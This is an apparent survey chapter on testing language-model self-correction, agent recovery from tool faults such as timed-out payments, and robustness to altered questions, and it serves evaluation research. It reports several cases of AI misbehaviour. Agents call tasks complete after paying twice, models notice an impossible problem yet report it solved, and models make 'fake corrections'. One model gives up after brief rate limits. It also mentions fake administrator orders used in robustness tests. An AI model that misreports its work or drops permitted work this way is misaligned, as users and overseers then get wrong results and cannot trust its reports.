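Kim and colleagues also inserted "Wait, is that correct?" into failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models, without saying what was wrong. This recovered around 15% of them. Near the end of a solution, letting the model continue from the same point without the phrase recovered almost none. Because the experiment used only failed solutions, it can't show whether the phrase would raise accuracy overall, a limitation it shares with Tsui's.

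Models sometimes recover from an error without correcting it in their written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters). In one case, the reasoning carried the error through to a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On school mathematics, the DeepSeek models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error and its consequences remained in the reasoning. They explicitly corrected the error in under 6% of cases.

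Phan and colleagues call this silent repair hidden self-correction. It also appeared on new, unpublished problems, so memorised answers can't fully explain it. It persisted when the researchers hid the question from the model after the reasoning stage, so working the problem out afresh can't fully explain it either. The pattern varies between models. On the school problems, Qwen3-4B repaired the error openly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%. On harder problems, the figures were 82% and 11%. A tester who counts only open repairs would badly underrate the DeepSeek models.

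Reasoning models also often reach an answer and then try other solutions in the same trace. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution with the later ones in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"). They tested two Qwen3 models and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. In all ten combinations of model and test, the later solutions more often turned a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. The shares were 13.0% and 7.1% for Qwen3-32B on AIME, and 21.2% and 0.9% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on GPQA.

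These percentages leave out questions that the model got right both times, so they overstate the loss on the whole test. If Qwen3-32B was right both times on 60% of the AIME questions, for example, the later solutions would lower its score by about 2.4 points. AIME 2025 also has only 30 questions. Jiang and colleagues have some interest in the result because they are promoting a method that discards the later solutions, but it fits with Mirzaei's result. A majority vote over independent attempts can override a mistake, while a later solution in the same trace follows everything the model has already written, and Sinha and colleagues found that past errors in the context make new ones more likely.

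The "forest" in the name refers to trees of errors, in which each original mistake is a root and the mistakes that follow from it are branches. Correcting the root slows the growth of the whole tree, but the root can still produce errors after a branch is corrected. When Qwen3-8B was told about an early error during its first solution, it fixed the error 67% of the time. In 32% of cases it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic, which the researchers call fake correction. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64% and refusals to 31%, and only about 5% of corrections were real. A phrase such as "I made a mistake" in a trace is therefore poor evidence of a repair, and the tester has to check whether the following steps use the corrected value.

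### Confidence at the moment of the error

Some agent harnesses prompt the model to state its confidence after each step, so that the software can go back when confidence drops. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether stated confidence drops when the model makes a mistake. Four open models, with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters and no special reasoning training, wrote 15,200 solutions to mathematics problems. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in each faulty solution. Theron checked 30 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 28.

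At the step with the first error, the four models' average stated confidence that their work was correct so far ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Stated confidence fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in at most 1.6% for the other three. A harness that relied on such a drop to detect errors would miss more than 90% of them.

Theron then tested repair separately by cutting the solution off at the error, replacing the model's confidence figure with 95% or 10%, and letting the model continue. The lower figure raised the share of correct final answers for all four models. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 2.0% to 24.5% and Llama from 10.6% to 20.8%. So the models could fix some errors once they had a reason to doubt the step, but even with an added instruction to re-examine doubtful work, none recovered in more than 40% of cases after seeing the 10% figure.

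Unlike Tsui and Kim and colleagues, Theron also measured the effect of misplaced doubt. After a sound step, the 10% figure cut Llama's share of right answers from 81.8% to 68.8%. With the instruction to re-examine, that share fell from 76.2% to 53.4%.

These gains and losses show how accurate an outside error detector would have to be. Without the extra instruction, a warning raises Llama's score by 10.2 points after a real error and lowers it by 13.0 points after a sound step. To break even, at least 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the warnings must be justified. For the other three models, the threshold ranges from 36% to 67%. Only about 24% of the unprompted doubts that Kim and colleagues counted were justified, which would be too low for any of these four models. Reasoning models may be better at rechecking a sound step without abandoning it, but Theron didn't test any.

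### Injected and natural errors

Many of these results depend on injected errors, which a tester or another model wrote. The results may not apply to a model's own mistakes, which could be different and harder for it to detect.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to recognise and correct injected errors in multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They then tested the models on new injected errors and on errors that the same base models had made naturally after training on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma 3 model recognised 83% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones.

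The injected errors looked like natural ones. In multiplication, the program that generated them could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. But the program placed wrong digits at random, whereas a model's own errors occur where the wrong digit is plausible to the model. That digit will probably also be plausible to a model with the same tendencies when it rereads the work.

The effect is also smaller for natural errors in Tsui's own test. Tsui took mistakes that small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They evidently could have corrected those errors, but they may not have known the right answer in the other cases. Tsui accepts that the 64.5% comes from a controlled design and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use.

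Hidden self-correction is also much rarer when errors arise naturally. On ordinary school mathematics problems without injected errors, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning 17.5% of the time, and reached one but still gave the right answer in 1.9% of all cases. It therefore silently recovered from about 11% of its own wrong conclusions, compared with 55% to 78% of injected errors. The gap also reflects problem difficulty, because Phan and colleagues injected errors into every problem, including the many that the model could easily solve, whereas natural errors occur mostly on the problems it finds hard.

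Injected errors are still useful for finding out why a model fails, because the tester knows exactly what is wrong and can change one thing at a time. But a realistic rate of self-correction has to come from the before-and-after table, filled in with the model's own answers.

This matters most for closed models, whose makers often hide the full reasoning and don't let outsiders write the beginning of a reply. Tsui could test only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The before-and-after table needs only a second message, so Stav and colleagues could include Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

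*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested newer closed models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in their vendors' own coding tools. It found that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. The fault there is in the problem rather than the model's reasoning, but a test of self-correction has to allow for the same behaviour, because a model may notice its own mistake, mention it in the trace, and still give the user the wrong answer.

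## Recovering from failures while using tools

An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, has to pay a bus company's $200 invoice. It sends the payment request to the bank and gets a timeout. The bank may have made the payment but failed to get the confirmation to the agent, it may never have received the request, or it may still be processing it. The agent sees the same message in each case. If the first payment went through and the agent makes a blind retry, sending the request again without checking, the bus company receives $400.

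A model correcting its own arithmetic can see the whole problem and can undo a bad correction by rewriting the text. But when a payment request fails, the information the model needs is in the bank's records, which the request may already have changed.

Some tool failures also produce no error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. When a tool reported an error, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as an invoice for $20 instead of $200, they did so 58.8% of the time. Some of that 58.8% may be false alarms, because in 26.8% of trials the agents reported problems that didn't exist. Telling the agents to check after every call didn't eliminate the difference in detection between the two kinds of failure.

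### What checking can and can't settle

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, software releases and similar work. Li made selected requests fail in 25,930 runs and kept a ledger of every action that took effect. The table shows how often the six strongest models carried out an action twice.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates |
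|---|---|---|
| Carried out, confirmation lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| Carried out, but the server reported a fault | Server error | 8% |
| Still in progress, carried out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| Delivered twice by the network | Success | 74% |

When a payment's confirmation is lost, strong models usually check the list of payments before trying again. This prevents a duplicate if the bank has already paid. But if the first request is still in progress, the payment isn't on the list yet, so the agent pays again and both payments go through. Two weaker models duplicated 18% of the actions whose confirmation was lost.

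Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicate payments unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Until the payment appears, the agent sees what it would see if the bank had never received the request. An agent that would eventually retry a lost request will therefore also retry one that is delayed long enough. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave 99% success. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%.

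An idempotency key, a unique reference sent with the payment, prevents most duplicate payments. The bank carries out only one request per key, however many times the request arrives. In Li's test, most services didn't accept keys. When every service did, the duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

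The strongest models duplicated about 30% of actions on services where they could look for the result themselves but the check was unreliable. They duplicated 13% on services that offered no check, because there they usually asked a human operator. After causing a duplicate, agents still reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so a tester can't rely on the agent's own report.

### Building a recovery test

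The tester starts with a task that the model can do when everything works, such as paying an invoice once. The harness then causes a fault at a known point. For the invoice, it lets the payment go through but replaces the bank's confirmation with a timeout.

*I-PTC* (2026) gives an example from a simulated version of Venmo, a payments app. The first request for the transaction history fails and the next one succeeds. Neither the prompt nor the documentation mentions the fault, so the agent can learn of it only from the error message. The same call fails in every run, so the tester can compare models on the same problem.

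*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its test faults on 57,240 discussions in public software projects that connect models to tools. About 91% of the test faults were permanent, and the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Developers are more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones, so the study is a stress test rather than an estimate of ordinary reliability.

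After the run, the tester checks the bank's payment history and closing balance to confirm that exactly one payment of $200 went to the right account. The balance alone isn't enough, because it would also be correct if the agent paid twice and then got a refund.

A failed run doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't recover, since it might have failed without the fault. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, therefore run each task twice from the same starting conditions, with and without the fault, and calculate:

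recovery score = pairs where both runs succeed / pairs where the fault-free run succeeds

UndoBench has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios from eight areas of business software. The main experiment tested two small Llama models on 12 of the workflows with one kind of fault, a lost confirmation. It compared 2,880 pairs of runs, one without the fault and one with it in each pair. The models succeeded without the fault in 2,406 pairs (83.5%). They also succeeded with the fault in 1,124 of those, for a recovery score of 46.7%. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would give 39.0%, but it would count ordinary failures as failures to recover. The recovery score has a drawback when comparing models, because a model that can do only the easy tasks is scored only on those.

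*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares runs from the same point in a task, with and without an attempt at recovery. The comparison shows how often the attempt turns a failing run into a success, and how often it causes a run to fail that would have succeeded.

### How the retry rule and the timing change the score

In UndoBench, the testers chose the rule for retrying. With plain retries, the Llama models scored 42.8%. Adding keys raised the score to 53.5%, but only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised them. On one of those three workflows, a wire transfer, the score rose from 65% to 100%.

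Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Without faults, these newer models did about as well as the Llama models, but with faults and plain retries they scored only 21.5%. The harness was applying a blind retry rule, so the low score doesn't show that the newer models have worse judgement. They scored 33.2% with keys that most services ignored, and 97.2% when every service recognised the keys.

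The timing of the fault matters too. The next table gives the newer models' recovery scores on four workflows.

| Retry rule | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with a key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If a tool call fails before the service has changed anything, the agent can safely retry, and checking the service's state first adds little. If the call fails after the change, checking prevents many duplicates. A failure partway through can leave half a database update or an unfinished upload, which the agent has to repair before it continues. Checking helped with these partial failures on only one of the four workflows. Four workflows are too few to give reliable general rates, but the differences between these cases show why one recovery score can't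 cover every kind of failure.

### Advice can help or stop a recovery

Many harnesses send the model advice after a failure. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests whether this helps, with 1,944 planned runs on an isolated copy of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and check the result. The faults included rate limits, server errors and withdrawn permissions.

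An agent that tried to finish too early got one more turn, with either specific advice or a neutral message. The neutral message helped separate the effect of the advice from that of the extra turn. Compared with the neutral message, advice changed the success rate by −8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. The last two results are inconclusive because some runs are missing. For GPT-4.1, the true difference across all planned pairs could be anywhere from −4.6 to +11.1 points.

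GPT-4o mini did worse with advice in 20 pairs and better in two. In each of those 20, the agent had hit a rate limit lasting one or five seconds. After receiving the advice, it stopped using its tools and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", but Gupta couldn't establish that this sentence was the cause. That instruction makes sense if the bank has refused a payment, but it is bad advice if the agent only has to wait five seconds.

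Later experiments used revised advice that also gave the agent information from the harness's records. GPT-4o mini then reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 after a neutral message. Advice couldn't improve the results of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 because they already completed all the recoverable cases with known results. In a separate study, though, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with advice in 17 paired comparisons and better in none. All 17 occurred during bursts of server errors.

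### Errors that arise naturally

As with written reasoning, a realistic recovery rate has to be measured on agents' own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label.

In one run, an agent searching for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake on the next step and later reopened the airline's page. Agents repaired without help 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). The desktop runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and the web runs from GPT-5 with different agent software, so the difference doesn't show that web errors are harder to repair. Among the desktop models, the repair rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7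 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The median successful repair came two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. A harness that intervenes immediately would interrupt many agents that were about to fix the problem. Waiting is reasonable when the agent has typed in the wrong box, but not when its next step might repeat a payment.

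Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, but 18.0% of those on which they repaired only some and 20.6% of those on which they repaired none. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, since easier tasks probably make both repair and completion more likely.

### The same error in a different message

If the bank's tool returns "service unavailable", the harness can leave this text in the tool's reply or repeat it in a new message to the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested such choices on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

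When a call failed temporarily and the error stayed in the tool's reply, five of the first six models retried the call at most 37% of the time. They retried almost every time when the harness removed the failed call and described it in the user's message. But removing the failed call made some Llama models keep trying after the tool had refused permission. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped 95% of the time with the original message, 2% when the harness removed the failed call, and 100% when the harness kept the call and added a new message after it.

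Woo and colleagues built this last method into the harness, the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a test of tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. A harness that was told the exact kind of fault had larger gains there, of 16.8 and 18.5 points respectively. The method made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

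For temporary errors, the model received an added message that repeating the call should work. This would be dangerous advice for a payment, because the bank may have paid even if the call timed out. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting the message to calls that are safe to repeat.

The wording of a task can also affect whether models recover from failures. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) tested cases where the first request had never taken effect. Agents recovered properly in 39 of 576 runs with the original instructions and in all 576 with clearer ones. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a second, unnecessary key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". The larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly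 every time.

### Finding the fault among parallel calls

Suppose an agent pays three invoices at once and then has to email a summary. If one confirmation goes missing, the agent should identify the unconfirmed payment, hold back the email and leave the other two payments alone.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests how well models recover from failures while using tools. It uses 10,626 partly completed plans that together cover 14 types of error. Some errors are recent, while others have spread through several rounds of work. The model has to explain what went wrong and revise the plan. An LLM judge does most of the scoring, and it gave the same mark as human annotators about 81% of the time.

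Every model completed at least 88.8% of the tasks, but none reached an average of 70 out of 100 for the structure of the plan, the diagnosis and the repair. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest averages, 69.2 for recent errors and 66.9 for errors that had spread, and completed about 94% of the tasks. Part of this gap comes from strict scoring, which deducts points for unnecessary changes and extra rounds.

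Guan and colleagues examined two models by error type, and redundant calls were the hardest errors for both to diagnose. These calls rarely cause a visible failure. A task can appear complete even if the model looked up an invoice twice, which wastes a little time, or paid it twice, which costs an extra $200.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

Li estimated how much the model, the harness and the service each contributed to differences in duplicate rates. The experiment combined leading models with three commercial harnesses and a simple one. When the agent could check what had happened, the model accounted for 39% of the explained variation, the service's rules for 42% and the harness for 3%. When checking couldn't show what had happened, the service's rules accounted for 88%, the model for 2% and the harness for none. The type of fault accounted for the rest in both cases.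 In a wider comparison that included weaker models, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in checkable cases.

The figures for the harness are low because these four harnesses behaved alike. A harness can still affect recovery. When Li added automatic retries, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The harness had repeated actions before the model saw an error.

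Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed the same recorded model responses through different versions of the software, so any differences in the results came from the software rather than the model. Simple versions repeated an action in 117 of 200 cases, while the full version never did. Another version also avoided duplicates, but after each of 100 crashes it couldn't establish whether the action had taken place.

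A larger model may not help either. Iannillo and colleagues found that under faults, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model kept no larger a share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter version. The three agent frameworks they tested differed in how well they handled faults, but the evidence that the framework matters more than model size is only suggestive.

How much of a recovery score reflects the model depends on the failure and the test setup. If a bank has made a payment and the agent can see it, avoiding a duplicate depends largely on whether the model checks before retrying. If the harness retries automatically, the model may never get the chance to check. If the first request is still in progress, a safe retry depends on the bank accepting a key that identifies both requests as the same payment. To compare models, a tester has to turn off automatic retries and give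 every model the same services and error messages.

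## Handling unusual and altered questions

Testers can also alter the question itself, instead of breaking something around it as they did in the tests of tool use. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates tasks that a model plainly can't do from tasks where it seems competent but gives unstable results. Small changes to a question can expose this instability if the tester knows how each change affects the correct response.

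### One question, three kinds of right response

In the question about the 23:40 bus, the trip takes 50 minutes, so the answer is 00:30. Altering the question can leave that answer the same, change it, or make the question unanswerable.

| Change | Altered question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "What time does a 50-minute trip end if the bus sets off at 23:40?" | 00:30 |
| Renaming | A ferry replaces the bus | 00:30 |
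| Typos | "A buss leaves at 23:40 and teh trip takes 50 minutes" | 00:30 |
| Irrelevant fact | "The bus has 44 seats" | 00:30 |
| Changed number | The bus leaves at 23:25 | 00:15 |
| New constraint | The bus also waits ten minutes at a depot, on top of the 50 | 00:40 |
| Missing information | No departure time | Ask for it |
| Contradiction | The bus also arrives before midnight | Say that the facts conflict |
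| False premise | "Why does the bus arrive before it leaves?" | Correct the premise |

A model that ignored every added sentence would correctly answer the question with the 44 seats but miss the ten-minute wait. If it instead objected to every odd detail, it would catch the contradiction but might also refuse the question with typos. A test with only one of the three groups of questions can therefore reward a bad habit. The altered riddles in Humanity's First Exam, for example, belong to the group in which the changes matter.

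### Why a bad variant looks like a bad model

Suppose a tester asks a language model to add an irrelevant sentence to a test question, and the model writes "The driver takes a ten-minute break halfway." A careful reader could reasonably answer 00:40, but the answer key still has 00:30. If 5 of 100 variants have this fault, a model that answers every original question correctly could score 95% on the variants. The tester would report a five-point loss of robustness caused entirely by the faulty variants.

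Testers can make variants from a template, which lets a program insert new names and numbers and recalculate the answer. Simple rules can add typos or extra spaces. Paraphrases and false premises usually come from a language model, so they need the most checking.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests whether models correct errors in routine requests, using 300 false premises written by Claude Opus 4.6. According to the paper, each premise was reviewed individually to confirm that it contained a false and checkable claim and that the accompanying explanation identified the error. For *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge examine 100 samples for every pairing of a benchmark with a type of change to its questions. Three experts also labelled 35 samples per pairing for the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words. The altered question kept all the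 crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

### GSM-Symbolic and its larger numbers

Even a valid variant can be harder for a reason the tester didn't intend. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and used each to produce 50 variants with new names and numbers, or 5,000 questions in all. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the variants than on the originals, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell by up to 65% when a question included one added clause that seemed relevant but wasn't.

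*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. Fifty variants of one problem provide less evidence than fifty separate problems, so its statistical model gave each of the 100 templates its own difficulty. Only eight models then showed a significant change. If no model had a real weakness, chance would produce about one such result among the 20 models, so the effect probably exists in some of them. The other 12 may also have a weakness that is too small to detect with 100 original problems.

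Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Microsoft's phi-2 no longer showed a drop when it wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that it had understood the problems but miscalculated. For two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. All 20 models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about current models, but it does show that the same drop in score can have several causes.

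### Seven families of change

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) used the same 100 problems for a broader test. Six families of perturbation leave the answer unchanged, and a seventh leaves the problem without an answer. Unlike GSM-Symbolic, the test has no perturbations that change one answer into another.

A language model generated 5,673 candidates. A program checked that the original numbers were still there, and language models checked the meaning or, in the seventh family, that the question had no answer. These checks rejected 21% of the candidates, leaving 4,473.

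Each family has five levels. For five of the families, the level depends on how much of the text changed, measured character by character. If the generator produced a level 2 change when level 3 was intended, Golsefid recorded it as level 2. Conflicting instructions run from a mild suggestion at level 1 to a fake administrator's order at level 5.

The table gives each model's stability, which is its accuracy with more weight on heavily altered questions:

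stability = sum of (correctness × amount of change) / sum of (amount of change)

If a model correctly answers a question with 10% of its text altered but misses one with 40% altered, its accuracy is 50%, but its stability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2.

| Family | What the tester changes | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | Nothing | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
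| Semantic variation | Wording | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Input quality | Typos and damaged words | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Structure and format | Layout | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Context interference | Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Context load | Padding on the same topic | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | Orders that contradict the task | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
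| Knowledge boundary | Whether an answer exists | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Golsefid also reports each model's collapse point, the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its baseline. With conflicting instructions, GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 2, Phi-4-mini at level 4, and the other two at level 5. With irrelevant sentences, GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 1 and the other three did not collapse.

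The five levels of the knowledge-boundary family are different types of unanswerable question rather than increasing strengths. Models recognised when information was missing 92% to 95% of the time and when evidence was fabricated 78% to 90% of the time. They did worse on values that nobody can know yet (36% to 74%) and on invented entities (33% to 67%). On impossible premises, three of the models succeeded only 7% or 8% of the time, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model on ordinary problems, succeeded 47% of the time.

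These impossible premises appear at level 5 and account for much of the fall in overall accuracy there, so the fall shouldn't be attributed to stronger rewording or more typos. GPT-4o mini, one of the four models under test, also graded the responses to unanswerable questions, and Golsefid recommends checking a sample against human judgements. The conflicting instructions raise another validity problem, because a model that obeys a user's "ignore that" may be following a changed request rather than failing the original one.

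### How much wording matters in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, changed eight existing benchmarks in ways that keep the correct answers the same. The table shows the largest drop in score within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas or explanations | Paraphrases |
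|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Large models coped much better than Llama 3.1 8B with stray characters, but not much better with damaged words. Picking the worst result in each group exaggerates the losses somewhat, because one of several noisy scores will always be the lowest. The results may understate the harm from paraphrasing, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have used the sort of language that models handle best.

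A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Adding quotation marks or line breaks changed the order most, while splitting words barely affected it. Models with almost equal scores can swap places after a tiny change, so the 63% doesn't mean that most comparisons are worthless.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording:

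brittleness = variation between wordings of the same question / total variation

Suppose a tester asks 50 questions in ten wordings each, and a model answers 80% correctly. If it gets 40 questions right in every wording and ten wrong in every wording, its brittleness is 0%. If it gets every question right in eight of the ten wordings, its brittleness is 100%. Most of the open models had a brittleness of roughly 50%, and the two commercial models had more than 25%. These figures are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness.

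Models had to answer the multiple-choice questions with a letter, and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Written reasoning might have helped, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from word changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

### Does robustness come with skill?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that has mastered a task will also handle its variations. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that varied the wording, prompt examples, random noise and sampling temperature. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

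Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95% to 97% and robustness 81% to 94%. If errors had fallen at random across the configurations, robustness would have been only 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

The correlation between accuracy and robustness is strong partly because the datasets range from very easy to very hard. It is less reliable for choosing between two models with similar scores on the same task. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56%. Near 100% accuracy, the two measures are also linked by definition, because a model that is always right always gives the same answer.

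The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes per 100 answers, 5 of them because of wording, and a better model makes 2, one because of wording. The second model would have higher brittleness because wording causes half of its errors instead of a quarter, even though it is far more robust. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this kind of saturation explains the high brittleness of MMLU and GPQA.

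Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, studied individual problems from a competition, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge. Entrants have to predict from a model's internal state whether a correct answer would survive changes to the problem. The organisers consider only problems that the model solves every time. They then measure the largest fall in accuracy under seven kinds of change:

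largest drop = maximum of (accuracy on the original − accuracy on the altered version)

An answer counts as robust if the largest drop from altering the question is at most 0.10, and as spurious if it is at least 0.25. Anything in between is left unlabelled. If a model falls from 100% to 95% after renaming, 92% after typos and 70% after an added contradiction, the largest drop is 0.30 and the answer counts as spurious.

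When two models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs, which fits the idea that robustness depends more on the problem than on the model. Ishraq and colleagues built a predictor that treats easier problems as more robust. It was right on 28 of 34 cases, while always giving the same prediction for a model was right on 18. Its score for ranking robust answers above spurious ones, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.88 on these problems but only 0.35 on a second set, where the easier problems were less robust.

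The reversal may come from how the organisers made the labels. In the second set, they applied one damaging type of rewrite to 88% of the easiest problems and 45% of the hardest. Because the label depends on the worst result, an extra rewrite can only make an answer look more fragile. Among the 39 problems without this rewrite, the easier ones were again more robust, but the researchers chose that subset after seeing the reversal.

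The label also combines two abilities, handling rewordings and noticing contradictions. In the competition sample, an added contradiction decided the label in 43% of cases, and surface changes such as typos did so in 10% or fewer, though these percentages rest on only seven problems. An answer that counts as spurious may come from a model that handles every rewording well but fails to notice a contradiction.

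To decide between the two views, testers would need models that have the same accuracy on the same questions, well short of 100%. They would run each original question several times to measure ordinary randomness, then compare how much further each model's accuracy falls when questions are altered without changing their answers. If skill produces robustness, these losses should be nearly equal, and a lasting gap like the one between the two gpt-oss models would count against that view. The comparison should include current commercial models at normal reasoning effort, which neither study tested. It should exclude contradictions and false premises, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make no claim about them. Golsefid found that o4-mini could solve 98% of ordinary problems and still miss almost every impossible premise.

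### Questions that need a correction or a refusal

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models decline to answer when they should. According to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), it combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The reasons for declining include missing context, unclear intent, out-of-date information, false premises, and answers that are unknown or subjective. *Abstain-R1* (2026) summarises the results as showing that mainstream models often fail to abstain when they should. BrokenMath (2025) asks models to prove false versions of competition theorems. Judging by its results on the similar BrokenArXiv test, GPT-6 Astra has largely stopped offering proofs of false statements.

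Models seem to detect missing information more easily than false information. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compared unsupported claims that a model could use in its answer with equally coherent ones that it couldn't. Models adopted only the usable claims. Without a departure time, a model can't do the sum in the bus question, which gives it a reason to stop. It can still do the sum with a false time, so nothing forces it to check. This would explain why the models in the seven-family test detected over 90% of missing facts but few impossible premises.

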